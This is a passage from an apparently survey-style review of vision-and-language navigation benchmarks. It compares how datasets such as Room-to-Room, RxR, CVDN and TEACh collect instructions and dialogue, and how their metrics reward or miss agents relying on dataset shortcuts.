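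A high score on detailed routes is therefore weak evidence that an agent can search. Skill at searching may also be weak evidence that an agent can follow a route. An agent that is good at finding chairs can ignore most of the route and still stop in the right place, and only a score such as nDTW would show that it had strayed from the route.

### The same request in other words

Rewording an instruction should make no difference to an agent that understands it. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) tested new wordings separately from tasks that needed new behaviour. They trained a simulated robot, which chose from 70 ready-made skills at each step, on 150,000 instructions for moving household objects, such as putting an apple in the fridge. Its success rate on the training instructions was close to 100%, including in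 new houses. The rate was 38% on new wordings of familiar tasks and 45% on tasks that needed new behaviour, such as collecting every apple in the house.

Those results are from 2023, and a stronger language model would probably do better. Using a larger model from the same family raised the overall rate by four points. The 38% also covers more than rewording. One group of test instructions changes only word order and verbs ("In the fridge, stow an apple"). Another is also less detailed, because it replaces the object's name with a hint. For example, the person says they are hungry for something sweet and healthy, and the robot has to work out that an apple would do.

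OmniNavBench repeats the experiment with newer agents. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of the 1,779 instructions in three styles (concise, first-person and verbose), which gives 7,116 in all. They ran two agents on the four-legged robot:

| Agent | Wording | Success | Progress on the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | original | 8.74% | 35.3% |
| OmniNav | concise | 13.65% | 26.9% |
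| OmniNav | first person | 14.47% | 25.0% |
| OmniNav | verbose | 8.65% | 25.1% |
| Uni-NaVid | original | 1.96% | 44.5% |
| Uni-NaVid | concise | 4.55% | 38.7% |
| Uni-NaVid | first person | 5.83% | 39.8% |
| Uni-NaVid | verbose | 3.88% | 39.5% |

Success rose with the concise and first-person wordings, but progress on the separate parts fell with every rewording. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents overfit to particular sentence patterns, and the fall in progress supports this because it appears in all six comparisons. The rise in success is less certain. The percentages are consistent with roughly 100 episodes per robot, so Uni-NaVid's increase from 1.96% to 5.83% is about four episodes. This success rate also ignores skipped parts, so a shorter instruction might raise it by leading the agent to the final goal sooner.

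Benchmarks with a single wording per task can't show whether an agent's success depends on the phrasing. Room-to-Room and REVERIE each have about three instructions per route or object, but their usual scores average over them. Reporting how often an agent succeeds on all three would measure this dependence without extra runs.

### Why a detailed route leaves nothing to ask

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the result. Its value can be written as the expected score with the answer minus the expected score without it.

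Take the second instruction from the armchair example, and suppose that the hall has four doors, any of which could lead to the study. The armchair is 10 m away, and looking into a wrong room costs 8 m there and back. An agent that tries the doors in random order always succeeds in the end, after walking 10, 18, 26 or 34 m. Its average SPL is

(10/10 + 10/18 + 10/26 + 10/34) / 4 ≈ 0.56

If the agent first asks which door to take, the answer raises its SPL by 0.44, to 1. When the instruction gives the full route, it already names the door, so the agent's SPL is 1 without asking and the question adds nothing. Success rate is 1 in all of these cases, so a benchmark that reported only success would not measure the benefit of asking.

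If a person says "Find the chair" and means one of two chairs that are equally easy to reach, an agent that guesses succeeds half the time. Asking which chair the person means raises its success rate to 100%.

The early datasets fit this reasoning. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, the four navigation tasks with dialogue or requests for help (VLNA, HANNA, Talk the Walk and CVDN) all give high-level guidance rather than detailed directions.

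The argument depends on the directions being correct and the agent being able to follow them. A person giving directions may confuse left and right. An agent that has taken a wrong turn may no longer know which part of the route applies, and would then have good reason to ask where it is. Room-to-Room provides nobody to answer, so its agents can only guess or turn back.

A vague instruction gives the agent no reason to ask which object is meant if the scoring rule accepts any object that fits. ALFRED accepts any hot potato slice on any counter, and OmniNavBench counts an object search as complete within 1 m of any object that fits the description. REVERIE requires one particular object, but its designers gave the instruction writers extra information about similar rooms and objects so that the wording would single out the target. An agent in REVERIE could save some walking by asking where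 the object is, but it should seldom need to ask which object is meant. VL-LN names only a category and accepts just one object in it, so the agent has a reason to ask which one.

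## Where do the instructions and demonstrations come from, and does it change the results?

A program chose the routes in Room-to-Room, and crowd workers then wrote three sets of directions for each one, according to *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019). The program picked a start and a goal on the navigation graph and took the shortest path between them, provided it had four to six connections and was at least 5 m long.

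Most benchmarks start with a route and then collect instructions for it. This is cheap, and every instruction comes with a correct route. CVDN has no planned route, only the one taken by the person looking for the goal. Such routes include wrong turns and changes of mind, and in DialNav they are 1.62 times as long as the shortest path.

Jain and colleagues built R4R (Room-for-Room) from the routes in Room-to-Room. For *Room-Across-Room* (RxR), Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) collected new routes and spoken directions in the same buildings. More recently, language models have taken over much of the work of writing the instructions.

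| Benchmark | Routes from | Words from |
|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room | planner, always the shortest path | crowd workers |
| R4R | pairs of Room-to-Room routes, joined | the matching pairs of instructions |
| RxR | planner that must pass through certain rooms, plus people following the directions | native speakers, speaking aloud |
| CVDN | people looking for a goal | the same people, in conversation |
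| VLNVerse | program that samples paths | language models |

### What a shortest path gives away

If every reference route is the shortest one, an agent that heads straight for the goal takes the same path as one that follows the directions. An agent can also learn that goals in Room-to-Room lie about five moves away. Ku and colleagues tested how well an agent could do by relying on these regularities. Their agent ignores the instruction, makes the correct first move, then walks straight on for the average number of moves. It succeeded in 27.2% of Room-to-Room's unseen validation episodes and 13.7% of RxR's. RxR's routes are also longer, so not all of the drop comes from their shape.

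SPL, which penalises detours, makes the problem worse. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the described route winds through a building and ends near its start. An agent that cuts straight to the goal scores a perfect SPL of 1.0, while one that stays close to the described route scores 0.17.

### R4R: longer routes and a score for staying on them

Jain and colleagues made R4R by joining pairs of Room-to-Room routes and their instructions. The second route in each pair starts near the end of the first and is linked to it by the shortest path. The average route is about 20 m long, but the direct distance from start to goal is still about 10 m. They paired every instruction for the first route with every instruction for the second, which turned 2,249 instructions in the unseen validation buildings into 45,162 without adding any buildings or newly written sentences.

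They also proposed a score, Coverage weighted by Length Score (CLS), which came shortly before nDTW. With R for the reference route, Q for the agent's route, L for length and d(r, Q) for the distance from a reference point r to the nearest point of Q:

PC = (1/|R|) Σ exp( −d(r, Q) / 3 m )

CLS = PC · E / (E + |E − L(Q)|), where E = PC · L(R)

PC measures how much of the reference route the agent covered, and E is the expected path length for that coverage. An exact copy of the route scores 1. An agent that walks the whole route and back has full coverage at twice the length, and scores 0.5. CLS does not depend on the order of the points, so an agent that walks a round trip in the wrong direction also scores 1. nDTW pairs the points in order and would penalise that agent.

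Jain and colleagues trained one agent with a reward for reaching the goal and another with an added reward for CLS. They tested both with the full instruction, with only its last five words or so, and with none. These are the results in R4R's unseen buildings:

| Agent | Text in the test | Success | SPL | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the goal | full | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Rewarded for the goal | last five words | 23.4% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
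| Rewarded for the goal | none | 19.0% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| Rewarded for goal and route | full | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% |
| Rewarded for goal and route | last five words | 18.9% | 5.6% | 25.3% |
| Rewarded for goal and route | none | 15.5% | 4.9% | 23.0% |
| Random walk | none | 13.8% | 2.2% | 22.3% |

The agent with the goal reward stayed on the route no better than a random walk, and its CLS was the same whether it received five words or the whole instruction. It still had a higher success rate and SPL than the agent that followed the route more closely. On Room-to-Room the two agents scored almost the same (41.1% and 40.8% success, 47.4% and 50.9% CLS), so the difference would hardly have been visible on that dataset.

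*Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020) notes that R4R's instructions don't describe the stretches connecting the joined routes, and that the first instruction usually ends by telling the agent to stop when it is only halfway through the full route. Each half is also still a shortest path, so an agent can exploit that regularity within each half. But it can no longer assume that the full route is a shortest path. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021), whose method uses that assumption, had to drop it for R4R.

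### Agents without pictures or without words

Removing an input is a more direct way to find out what an agent needs. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) retrained the first Room-to-Room agent with the images, the instruction or both replaced by zeros. Every version still received its previous action and a list of available moves. They used both original training methods, teacher forcing and student forcing, where the agent follows its own choices.

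| Input | Teacher forcing, unseen buildings | Student forcing, seen buildings | Student forcing, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and words | 19.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| Words only | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Rule: pick a random direction and walk on | 16.3% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

Under teacher forcing, the agent without visual input did better in new buildings than the complete agent. Under student forcing, the complete agent led again, and both single-input agents did worse than the simple rule in new buildings. Whether they scored "above chance" depends on the baseline, since a random walk on the graph reaches the goal only 5.2% of the time in Jain and colleagues' tests. The result for seen buildings is harder to dismiss. An agent that had never read an instruction succeeded in 30.6% of those episodes, presumably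 because it had learned where routes in those houses tend to go.

When later studies repeated the test of withholding an input, the results differed by dataset. In VLN-CE, as described earlier, an agent kept most of its success without the instruction. On RxR, Ku and colleagues' agent succeeded in 22.2% of English episodes with both instructions and images, 16.0% with instructions only and 7.8% with images only. A random walk succeeded in 8.8%, so images alone gave no advantage, as RxR's designers intended.

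*Nav4Manip* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate and then handle objects, reports a version of the test on Room-to-Room. Its agent succeeded in 60.03% of unseen validation episodes with the right instructions and 19.36% with mismatched ones. The success rate of Jain and colleagues' 2019 goal-rewarded agent fell from 41.1% to 13.0% without instructions. Both agents kept about a third of their success without usable instructions. The agents and settings differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but better models have not removed the shortcut. *Nav4Manip* also reports 73.00% success where the initial rotation was under 30 degrees and 24.11% where it was 90 degrees or more.

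Current agents use their instructions, though not always the parts a person would. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* examines four of them on recorded routes. Between 42% and 55% of the image pixels that most influenced the next action (the top 10%) lay in regions that people had marked as important for it. Deleting a few words from the instruction left AwareVLN's predicted actions unchanged in 48% of cases, but NaVILA's in only 3%. The researchers suggest overfitting, narrow training data or shortcuts as possible reasons.

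Running the same episode twice with a small change in the words can catch such shortcuts. *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAW2, a set of such pairs for the continuous version of Room-to-Room. Some pairs reverse a direction, so an agent that understands it should go a different way. Others remove the route information, or change the wording but keep the meaning. An agent that behaves the same after "left" becomes "right" can still have a good success rate.

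### RxR: spoken directions with a record of the speaker's view

RxR has about 126,000 instructions for 16,522 routes, in English, Hindi and Telugu. Native speakers wrote every instruction from scratch, without translating. The planner chooses a sequence of up to five rooms, then finds the shortest path through them, and the selection favours routes that are not the shortest from start to finish. As a result, 44.5% of the routes are longer than necessary, and across the whole dataset routes are 27.4% longer than necessary on average. Routes average 14.9 m, against 9.4 m in Room-to-Room.

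Ku and colleagues had a speaker, called the guide, move along a route in the simulator, describe it aloud, and then type up the recording. Speech recognition gave the time of each word and the simulator logged where the guide's virtual camera pointed, so each word is matched to the view the guide had on screen while saying it. A second person, the follower, listened to the recording and tried to walk the route, and the simulator logged that camera as well. Followers reached the goal in 93.9% of cases. This figure overstates how easy the directions are to follow, because when followers failed, Ku and colleagues collected more attempts and kept the most successful guide-follower pair.

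The instructions average 78 words, well over twice as many as in Room-to-Room. English instructions averaged 129 words from American speakers and 87 from Indian speakers. Ku and colleagues attribute this difference to the habits of each group of workers rather than to the language. An agent trained on one group's instructions may therefore learn that group's conventions along with its English.

Since RxR has both planner routes and human ones for the same words, it allows a fair comparison of demonstrations. Ku and colleagues trained agents on 42,000 examples of either kind and measured SDTW (nDTW counted only for successful episodes):

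| Demonstrations | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20.3% | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| People | 18.5% | 22.7% | 22.0% |
| Both | 21.0% | 24.0% | 24.2% |

Neither human nor planner demonstrations are consistently better. Combining them helped every time, but it also doubled the number of examples. These human routes come from people who had directions and mostly succeeded, so they resemble the planner's. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the detours people make when they have to search.

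RxR's test uses almost none of what makes the dataset unusual. It scores where the agent goes and how closely it follows the route, without using the gaze records. Ku and colleagues used those records in training to teach the agent to look where people had looked. People saw about 27% of their surroundings at each stop after the first, while an agent normally takes in the whole panorama. The results were mixed, and applying the same method to the words did not help.

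Guides averaged 458 seconds and followers 132, so the final dataset took more than 20,000 hours of work, not counting discarded attempts. The time required is the main argument for letting machines write directions.

### Can people follow machine-written directions?

In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had 37 English speakers follow directions through Room-to-Room's buildings, for a total of 11,886 attempts. Some directions came from two trained generators, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, or from a program that filled in templates. Others were human directions that the researchers had deliberately damaged. The table covers routes in buildings the generators had trained on. Quality is the follower's rating, from 1 to 5.

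| Directions | Followers who succeeded | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.1% | 4.25 |
| Human, with steps dropped, repeated or shuffled | 62.6% | 3.85 |
| Human, with direction words swapped | 58.9% | 3.67 |
| Human, with objects swapped | 51.3% | 3.33 |
| EnvDrop | 47.7% | 3.83 |
| Templates | 43.6% | 3.48 |
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3% | 3.64 |

People navigated better with deliberately corrupted human directions than with any of the machine-written ones. The ratings mostly don't reflect this. EnvDrop's directions got higher quality ratings than human directions with the left and right turns scrambled, but fewer people reached the destination with them.

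The gap between machine-written and human directions narrowed within a year. *Less is More* (Wang, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021) introduced Marky-mT5, which first picks out the landmarks a person might mention and then writes directions around them. On Room-to-Room's routes in new buildings, people succeeded with 70.8% of its directions and 74.9% of human ones. With 783 attempts on each side, that difference could be chance, but Marky-mT5 used more than twice as many words and its directions took longer to follow. On RxR's longer routes, people succeeded with 61.5% of Marky-mT5's directions and 78.4% of human ones, a difference too large to be chance with 4,551 attempts on each side.

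A navigation agent that followed the same RxR directions succeeded with 55.7% of the machine-written ones and 56.5% of the human-written ones, whereas human followers showed a clear gap of 17 points. The agent's success rate fell to 29.6% with an older generator's directions, so it could tell bad directions from decent ones but not make finer distinctions.

Comparing directions automatically with a human text is an even worse guide to their quality. Measures such as BLEU and CIDEr, which researchers developed for translation and image captions, count the words and phrases that two texts share, but two good descriptions of a route can mention different things. When Marky-mT5 had to find its own landmarks instead of using those from human directions, its CIDEr score fell from 31.7 to 7.5, while the success rate of people following its directions fell only from 63.3% to 61.5%. Zhao and colleagues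 had already found BLEU, CIDEr and two similar measures ineffective for navigation directions, and recommended SPICE only for comparing whole systems. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) still uses all four of the measures they rejected, along with tests on navigation agents.

### Training on generated language

Poor directions can still be useful for training. Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop supplied about 170,000 extra examples with generated directions, and by 2021 nearly all the best agents trained on similar data. Jain and colleagues found that the middle of many generated directions had little to do with the route. They argued that if such text raised scores, the scores could not be measuring whether agents followed directions closely.

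Newer instruction generators are better. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024) lets a generator and a navigator improve each other's training data in turn. Its navigator was the first to beat people's SPL of 76% on Room-to-Room. SPL puts people at some disadvantage because they look around and double back, while an agent can learn from the data that every route is a shortest path. For continuous environments, *VTInstructor* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws the upcoming path, the turns and the goal onto the images before a model describes them. Adding these descriptions to the training data raised agents' success by about three points on both Room-to-Room and RxR.

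Adding generated text to the training data does not always help. Ku and colleagues machine-translated every RxR instruction into the other two languages, which doubled the training data, but success rates fell in all three languages, from 22.2% to 20.0% in English. They suspect that translations for the same routes add little. When generated text is used only for training, this kind of problem shows up as long as the test instructions come from people.

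### Testing on generated language

When the test itself is machine-written, a flaw in the text looks like a failure of the agent. Lin and colleagues' VLNVerse is an example. One program drafts rigid sentences from the simulator's own record of the scene, a second describes the images along the path, and a later step combines the two. Other recent benchmarks use people to check the text, in different ways:

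- *HumanoidVLN* (2026) has 933 test episodes. A trained annotator watched the video of every route and corrected the order of actions, the landmarks and the stopping point. A second annotator reviewed a random 20%.
- *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026) had people rate 640 instructions on alignment with the route, style, geometry, landmarks and fluency. The mean was 5.2 out of 6.
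- *Tiresias* (2026) used the same five criteria on 1,200 episodes, with volunteers from the researchers' own group, and reports 5.37 out of 6.
- *Systematic Multi-Agent Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), where several robots share a mission, rejects any instruction that does not by itself determine a successful result. People then removed faulty missions from the validation and test sets.

The raters and reviewers in the first three cases saw the route before judging the instructions, which is a serious weakness. For example, Marky-mT5 sometimes writes "leave the room" for a room with several exits. This is accurate to someone who has just watched the video, but a person who doesn't know the route will get stuck.

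*Can LLMs Generate Human-Like Wayfinding Instructions?* (2024) has the same limitation. After watching a video of the path, 73.3% of participants believed an agent could reach the target room with the generated directions, and 16.5% noticed that the directions mentioned objects that were not there.

Directions generated by a language model can also be more complex and detailed than people's, as *Robots Ask the Way* (2026) found when it had 20 people give directions to a robot. In a test of 100 episodes, the robot's "finding success" was 72% with the human directions and 78% with the generated ones, but its overall success was slightly higher with the human ones, at 23% against 20%. The test is too small to settle whether the difference in style matters.

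### When it is acceptable, and how to check

Generated instructions are easiest to justify when a program can work out the right answer independently of the wording. *If, Then, Otherwise* (2026) has more than 11,500 generated instructions that tell the agent to do one thing if a condition holds in the scene and another if it does not. The benchmark's record of each scene determines the correct branch. Four agents often moved plausibly but followed the wrong branch, which ordinary success rates did not reveal. Thousands of such instructions are unlikely to appear in recorded speech, so templates or models are the practical way to get them.

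For ordinary directions, the best check is to have people who have never seen the route follow them. VLNVerse's step-by-step directions have in effect passed this check, since volunteers succeeded with them about as often as people did with Room-to-Room's human-written ones, so most of the text must be usable. *GROKE* (2026) proposes using a language model instead of people, and the model follows the directions on map data without images. The method has at least some basis in human results, because people had succeeded with 86% and 84% of the directions in its two test sets, but it can only check what the map records.

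A stricter version would give different people human directions and machine-written directions for the same routes and compare how many arrive. About 115 attempts with each kind would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as the one on RxR. At two and a half minutes an attempt, that is roughly ten hours of work. Showing that the two kinds are equally good to within four points would take well over a thousand attempts each, which is still far less work than recording RxR.

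## What forms of dialogue have been recorded, and which part is scored?

The people who tested machine-written directions could not ask what a phrase meant. In other datasets, the person finding the way could talk to a partner. These datasets differ in who could start an exchange, whether the two had to take turns, and what the partner knew. The table orders the forms of dialogue from least to most free.

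| Form | Who may start | Must the partners alternate? | What the partner knows | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction | the person, once | the agent cannot reply | the whole route | Room-to-Room |
| Several instructions | the person or a program, one goal after another | the agent cannot reply | the goals | GOAT-Bench |
| Request for help without words | the agent | yes, one answer per request | the way to the goal, or part of it | HANNA, Just Ask |
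| Question and answer in turns | the person finding the way | yes | that person's view and the next part of the route | CVDN |
| Free-form chat | either partner | no | differs by dataset | Talk the Walk, RobotSlang, TEACh, SDN |

These rules apply to the recordings or, in HANNA and Just Ask, to a simulated partner. Most tests on CVDN, RobotSlang and TEACh replay a finished conversation, so the agent has no more influence over what it is told than an agent in Room-to-Room, though its instruction is longer and less tidy.

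### Asking for help without words

Nguyen and Daumé III (2019), in *Help, Anna!*, built HANNA in the Room-to-Room buildings without recording any new language. The agent receives a command such as "find a mug" and moves between camera positions. Simulated helpers are scattered through the building, and the agent can call one from up to 2 m away with a signal that contains no words. The agent then gets a Room-to-Room instruction for a route that starts nearby and a picture of the spot where it should leave that route. The simulator picks the nearby route that passes closest to the goal, so the help depends on where the agent is.

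The only human behaviour on record is therefore route-writing by people who never spoke to anyone. The agent has to decide when to call, follow the directions it gets, and stop within 2 m of an object of the right kind. These are the results in unseen buildings:

| When the agent asks | Success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.10% | 0 |
| At random | 35.97% | 6.6 |
| After every five steps | 33.62% | 7.1 |
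| When it has learned to | 45.43% | 4.4 |

Most of the gain comes from having help at all, and good timing adds about ten percentage points. The words in the help also matter, since an agent that received only the pictures succeeded in 29.91% of tasks. When a program carried out the helpers' directions perfectly, success rose to 79.01%, so more than half of the agent's failures came from following the directions badly.

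*Just Ask* (Chi et al., 2019) removes language from the answer as well. Its agent follows Room-to-Room directions and can signal at any point that it is lost. A simulated user then supplies the correct next move. Success in unseen buildings rose from 47.1% to 80.7%, with an average of two questions per episode. An episode has only about five moves, so the simulated user chose roughly two-fifths of the moves. The result measures the value of a few correct moves and provides little evidence about conversation.

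The agent in that experiment asks whenever the probabilities of its two best moves differ by less than a threshold. A second agent learned when to ask, with a penalty for each question. Because real people give wrong directions, Chi and colleagues also replaced some answers with wrong moves, usually ones close to the right direction. With 40% of answers at risk of being replaced, the threshold agent still asked roughly two questions, and its success rate fell to 56.2%. The second agent's success rate fell only from 73.2% to 72.2%, but it asked 4.4 questions instead of 1.9, close to one per move. HANNA and Just Ask both report the number of requests next to the success rate, so readers can see these extra questions.

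### Question and answer in turns: CVDN

In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) recorded the CVDN dialogues by pairing online workers as "Navigator" and "Oracle". Both saw a hint, such as "The goal room contains a plant", that always fitted two to four rooms in the house. The Navigator moved first and could stop at any time to type a question. After a wrong guess at the goal room, the Navigator had to ask a question before moving again. The Oracle watched the Navigator's view throughout and, when answering, also saw an animation of the next five moves on the shortest path.

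The 2,050 dialogues average 82 words and about three exchanges. In roughly 5% of them, the Navigator found the room by luck without asking anything. Thomason and colleagues examined 100 of the dialogues that had at least one exchange. In 12.5% of these, a speaker corrected a mistake, and in 14%, understanding a message required knowing where the Navigator had already been.

To make a test, they cut each dialogue after every exchange, which gave 7,415 test and training cases. In each case the agent starts where the human Navigator was standing at that moment. It receives the name of the target object and all the questions and answers so far, and has to move towards the goal room. The score, goal progress, is the number of metres by which the agent shortens its walking distance to the goal. With G for the goal room, x₀ for the start and x_T for the stopping point:

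GP = d(x₀, G) − d(x_T, G)

Goal progress measures how much closer the agent gets to the goal after an answer, with no separate credit for arriving. An agent that starts 20 m from the goal room and stops 13 m away scores 7 m, while one that starts 3 m away and walks in scores 3 m.

The first baseline adapted the original Room-to-Room agent. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026), published in October, compares newer ones. The table gives goal progress in the unseen test buildings:

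| Agent | Goal progress |
|---|---|
| Random direction, up to five steps | 0.83 m |
| 2019 baseline, images only | 1.74 m |
| 2019 baseline, dialogue only | 1.40 m |
| 2019 baseline, images and target object | 1.90 m |
| 2019 baseline, images, target and last answer | 2.05 m |
| 2019 baseline, images and full dialogue | 2.35 m |
| HAMT | 5.58 m |
| VLN-PETL | 6.13 m |
| VLN-AIEP | 6.90 m |
| NaviLLM | 7.90 m |
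| Human Navigators, approximately | 8.48 m |

NaviLLM, a model with about 7.4 billion parameters, comes within 0.6 m of the human score. It no longer leads on the unseen validation buildings, where it scores 6.16 m, against 6.44 m for the much smaller VLN-AIEP and about 8 m for people.

None of these agents produces dialogue. In one recorded exchange, the Navigator asks "Should I turn left down the hallway ahead?" and the Oracle answers "ya". An agent tested on this exchange starts at the same spot with both messages in its input. If it turns left and gets 8 m closer to the goal, it scores 8 m. The human Navigator had already noticed that the hallway was a doubtful choice, stopped before taking it, and worded a question that a short answer could settle, so the agent did not have to do any of this.

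*RMM* (2020) points out that the CVDN release has no baseline for interactive dialogue, and trains agents to take both roles instead.

### A guide who has to find the tourist: Talk the Walk

*Talk the Walk* (de Vries, Shuster and colleagues, 2018) withholds the tourist's location from the guide, whereas the Oracle in CVDN always knows where the Navigator is. The researchers photographed street corners in five New York neighbourhoods and collected more than 10,000 successful dialogues between pairs of online workers, each made up of a tourist and a guide. The tourist sees the street in every direction but has no map. The guide has a map of 16 corners with labels such as "bar" or "bank", and knows which corner is the target. When the guide thinks the tourist has arrived, they ask the system to check, and each pair has three attempts.

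Pairs succeeded in 76.74% of the tasks they finished, with about eight messages from the tourist and nine from the guide. de Vries and colleagues deliberately left street names off the map, because a guide who knew the tourist's exact position could simply send a list of moves, with no need for discussion. The tourist could chat and walk at the same time, which is evidence against Banerjee and colleagues' label of strict turn-taking.

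One test scores only the guide's task of finding the tourist. A model reads a message that a human tourist wrote and chooses one of the 16 corners. It was right 16.17% of the time, or 20.33% when it could read up to five messages, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. Accuracy was 29.05% when a trained language model wrote the messages. The human messages were often vague ("a field of some type"), while the generated ones usually named a landmark on the map. The generated messages suited the model that read them, but nobody checked whether a human guide would prefer them.

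In the baseline for the full task, the guide gives no directions. The tourist program wanders at random and reports what it passes, and the guide program estimates the tourist's position and asks for a check when the tourist seems to be at the target. The tourist receives a list of landmarks instead of photographs. In the best version, the two programs communicated through learned lists of numbers instead of sentences. It reached the target in 88.33% of test episodes, more often than people did, but it took 34 steps and people took 15. With messages in English, the success rate was 50.00%, compared with 18.75% for three blind guesses.

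### Free chat with a real rover: RobotSlang

In RobotSlang, the guide, or "Commander", also cannot see the robot, but has a map of the maze and a photograph of the next object. The "Driver" sees only through the robot's camera. Either can type at any time. The 169 sessions average 28 messages and six and a half minutes. They took place in 116 mazes, each with three objects to visit in order. Sixteen students took part, and a leaderboard rewarded fast teams.

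Banerjee and colleagues analysed 34 of the conversations. In 53% the Commander referred to somewhere the rover had already been, and in about 15% the Commander and Driver had to work out the rover's position again partway through. In 12% the Commander told the Driver to carry on alone.

In the first of two tests, a model reads the opening of a conversation and marks the rover's position on the map. Banerjee and colleagues give only a human result for this test. Eight people who had not been in the recordings were off by 0.446 m on average, less than twice the rover's length.

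In the second test, the agent has to reach the next object, and its input includes the whole conversation that guided the human Driver there. In one example, the Commander explains where to go next only after the Driver reports being back at the green walls. The agent gets both messages before it moves, so it never has to report its own position and can read a correction before making the mistake.

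Even with this advantage, the first agent made little use of the conversation. In the test mazes, an agent that stopped immediately was on average 4.33 m from the object along the shortest path. The agent with simulated vision ended 3.38 m away with the dialogue and 3.32 m away without it. In the validation mazes, the dialogue brought it 0.15 m closer. The test set's 84 cases from 28 sessions could easily hide a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

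### Free chat about household chores: TEACh

In TEACh, a "Commander" guides a "Follower" through chores that range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. The Commander has more information than any other human partner in these datasets: the task and its remaining steps, a map, a search tool for objects, and the Follower's view. The Follower starts without knowing the task, but only the Follower can touch objects. Both can type at any time. A session averages 14 messages and 132 Follower actions.

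Workers completed 3,320 sessions successfully, and Padmakumar and colleagues use 3,047 of these for the tests because some sessions would not replay properly in the simulator. The figure of 3,215 in their comparison table is unexplained.

They built three tests on the recordings:

- Execution from Dialogue History (EDH): the agent receives the messages and actions up to some point in a session, and must make the same changes to the room as the human Follower made next. There are 11,176 such cases.
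- Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD): the agent receives the whole conversation at the start and must do the whole job.
- Two-Agent Task Completion (TATC): the test described earlier, in which two programs talk to each other.

Only TATC requires a model to produce language. Padmakumar and colleagues compare TfD to ALFRED because the model receives the conversation as one block of instructions.

In the TEACh paper, the EDH baseline succeeded in 5.02% of cases in unseen test rooms. It succeeded in 4.23% without the dialogue and 2.03% without images. The paper concludes that its models gained little from the language. On TfD the success rate was 0.17%. The TATC baseline is a pair of hand-written programs that took about 150 hours to build. It completed 24.40% of sessions overall, including 55% of the coffee tasks and none of the breakfasts. The programs never exchange ordinary sentences, only action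 names with screen coordinates, such as where to click to pick up a mug. Their overall success rate is the highest in the paper, though the three tests are too different to compare directly.

A learned Follower did much worse than the hand-written one. Deitke and colleagues report that its success rate was nearly 0% when a simple program sent it the text of each next step.

Later work has mostly kept using the recorded conversations. *HELPER-X* (2024) uses a language model to turn a TfD dialogue into a plan. *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) evaluates on TEACh but uses three settings of its own, such as dialogue that changes during the task, so its results are hard to compare with the original ones.

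### Is a replayed conversation a good test?

Thomason and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to navigate from a dialogue history before any other work on dialogue navigation can succeed. Replaying recordings also takes few resources, gives every agent the same words, and doesn't penalize an agent that understands answers well for asking bad questions.

Cost is a stronger argument against using human guides while researchers are still developing an agent than it is for a single final test. Thomason and colleagues checked their agents on the validation buildings every 100 training steps for 20,000 steps, and hiring human guides for 200 rounds of testing per agent would be impractical. For a final test, the 1,384 CVDN test cases come from roughly 380 dialogues. Each worker earned $1.25 per dialogue in 2019, so human guides for all the dialogues would cost about $480. The same estimate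 for TEACh's 770 test sessions is about $9,000, based on the $105,000 total cost of its recordings.

A benchmark can be repeatable without using a fixed conversation. HANNA's helpers give the same answer in the same situation, wherever the agent goes, but their answers are stock directions that nobody wrote in reply to a question. Even with these repeatable helpers, Nguyen and Daumé III had to recalculate their results, because a detail of their software made an agent's behaviour on one task depend on which other tasks ran alongside it. The headline success rate fell from 47.45% to 45.43%.

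These tests isolate comprehension only if agents need the dialogue to score well. In the first RobotSlang and TEACh results, removing the dialogue changed the test scores very little. In CVDN, the full dialogue added 0.45 m to what the 2019 baseline achieved with only the images and the target object. Newer agents may use the conversation much more, but a high score alone can't establish this. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* tests how much each part of VLN-AIEP contributes on Room-to-Room but not on CVDN. Running VLN-AIEP on CVDN without the answers would show how much of its 6.90 m depends on them.

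A recorded question also reflects what confused a person. Chi and colleagues argue that other things may confuse an agent, so it should ask questions based on its own uncertainty. CVDN offers some support for this. In the analysed dialogues, 23% of the Navigator's messages had almost no content, such as "Ok, now where?", which shows that a person was stuck but not why. TEACh's tests also use only sessions in which the pair succeeded, so an agent never faces a conversation that ended in failure.

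The most serious problem is that once the agent leaves the recorded path, the next recorded answer no longer fits, which is why SDN's test stayed teacher-forced. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about training, where recorded examples stop being valid once either the route or the dialogue changes. CVDN's test avoids the problem by putting the agent back on the human's path before each exchange. The recorded dialogue then still fits the agent's position, but a wrong turn cannot affect later exchanges.

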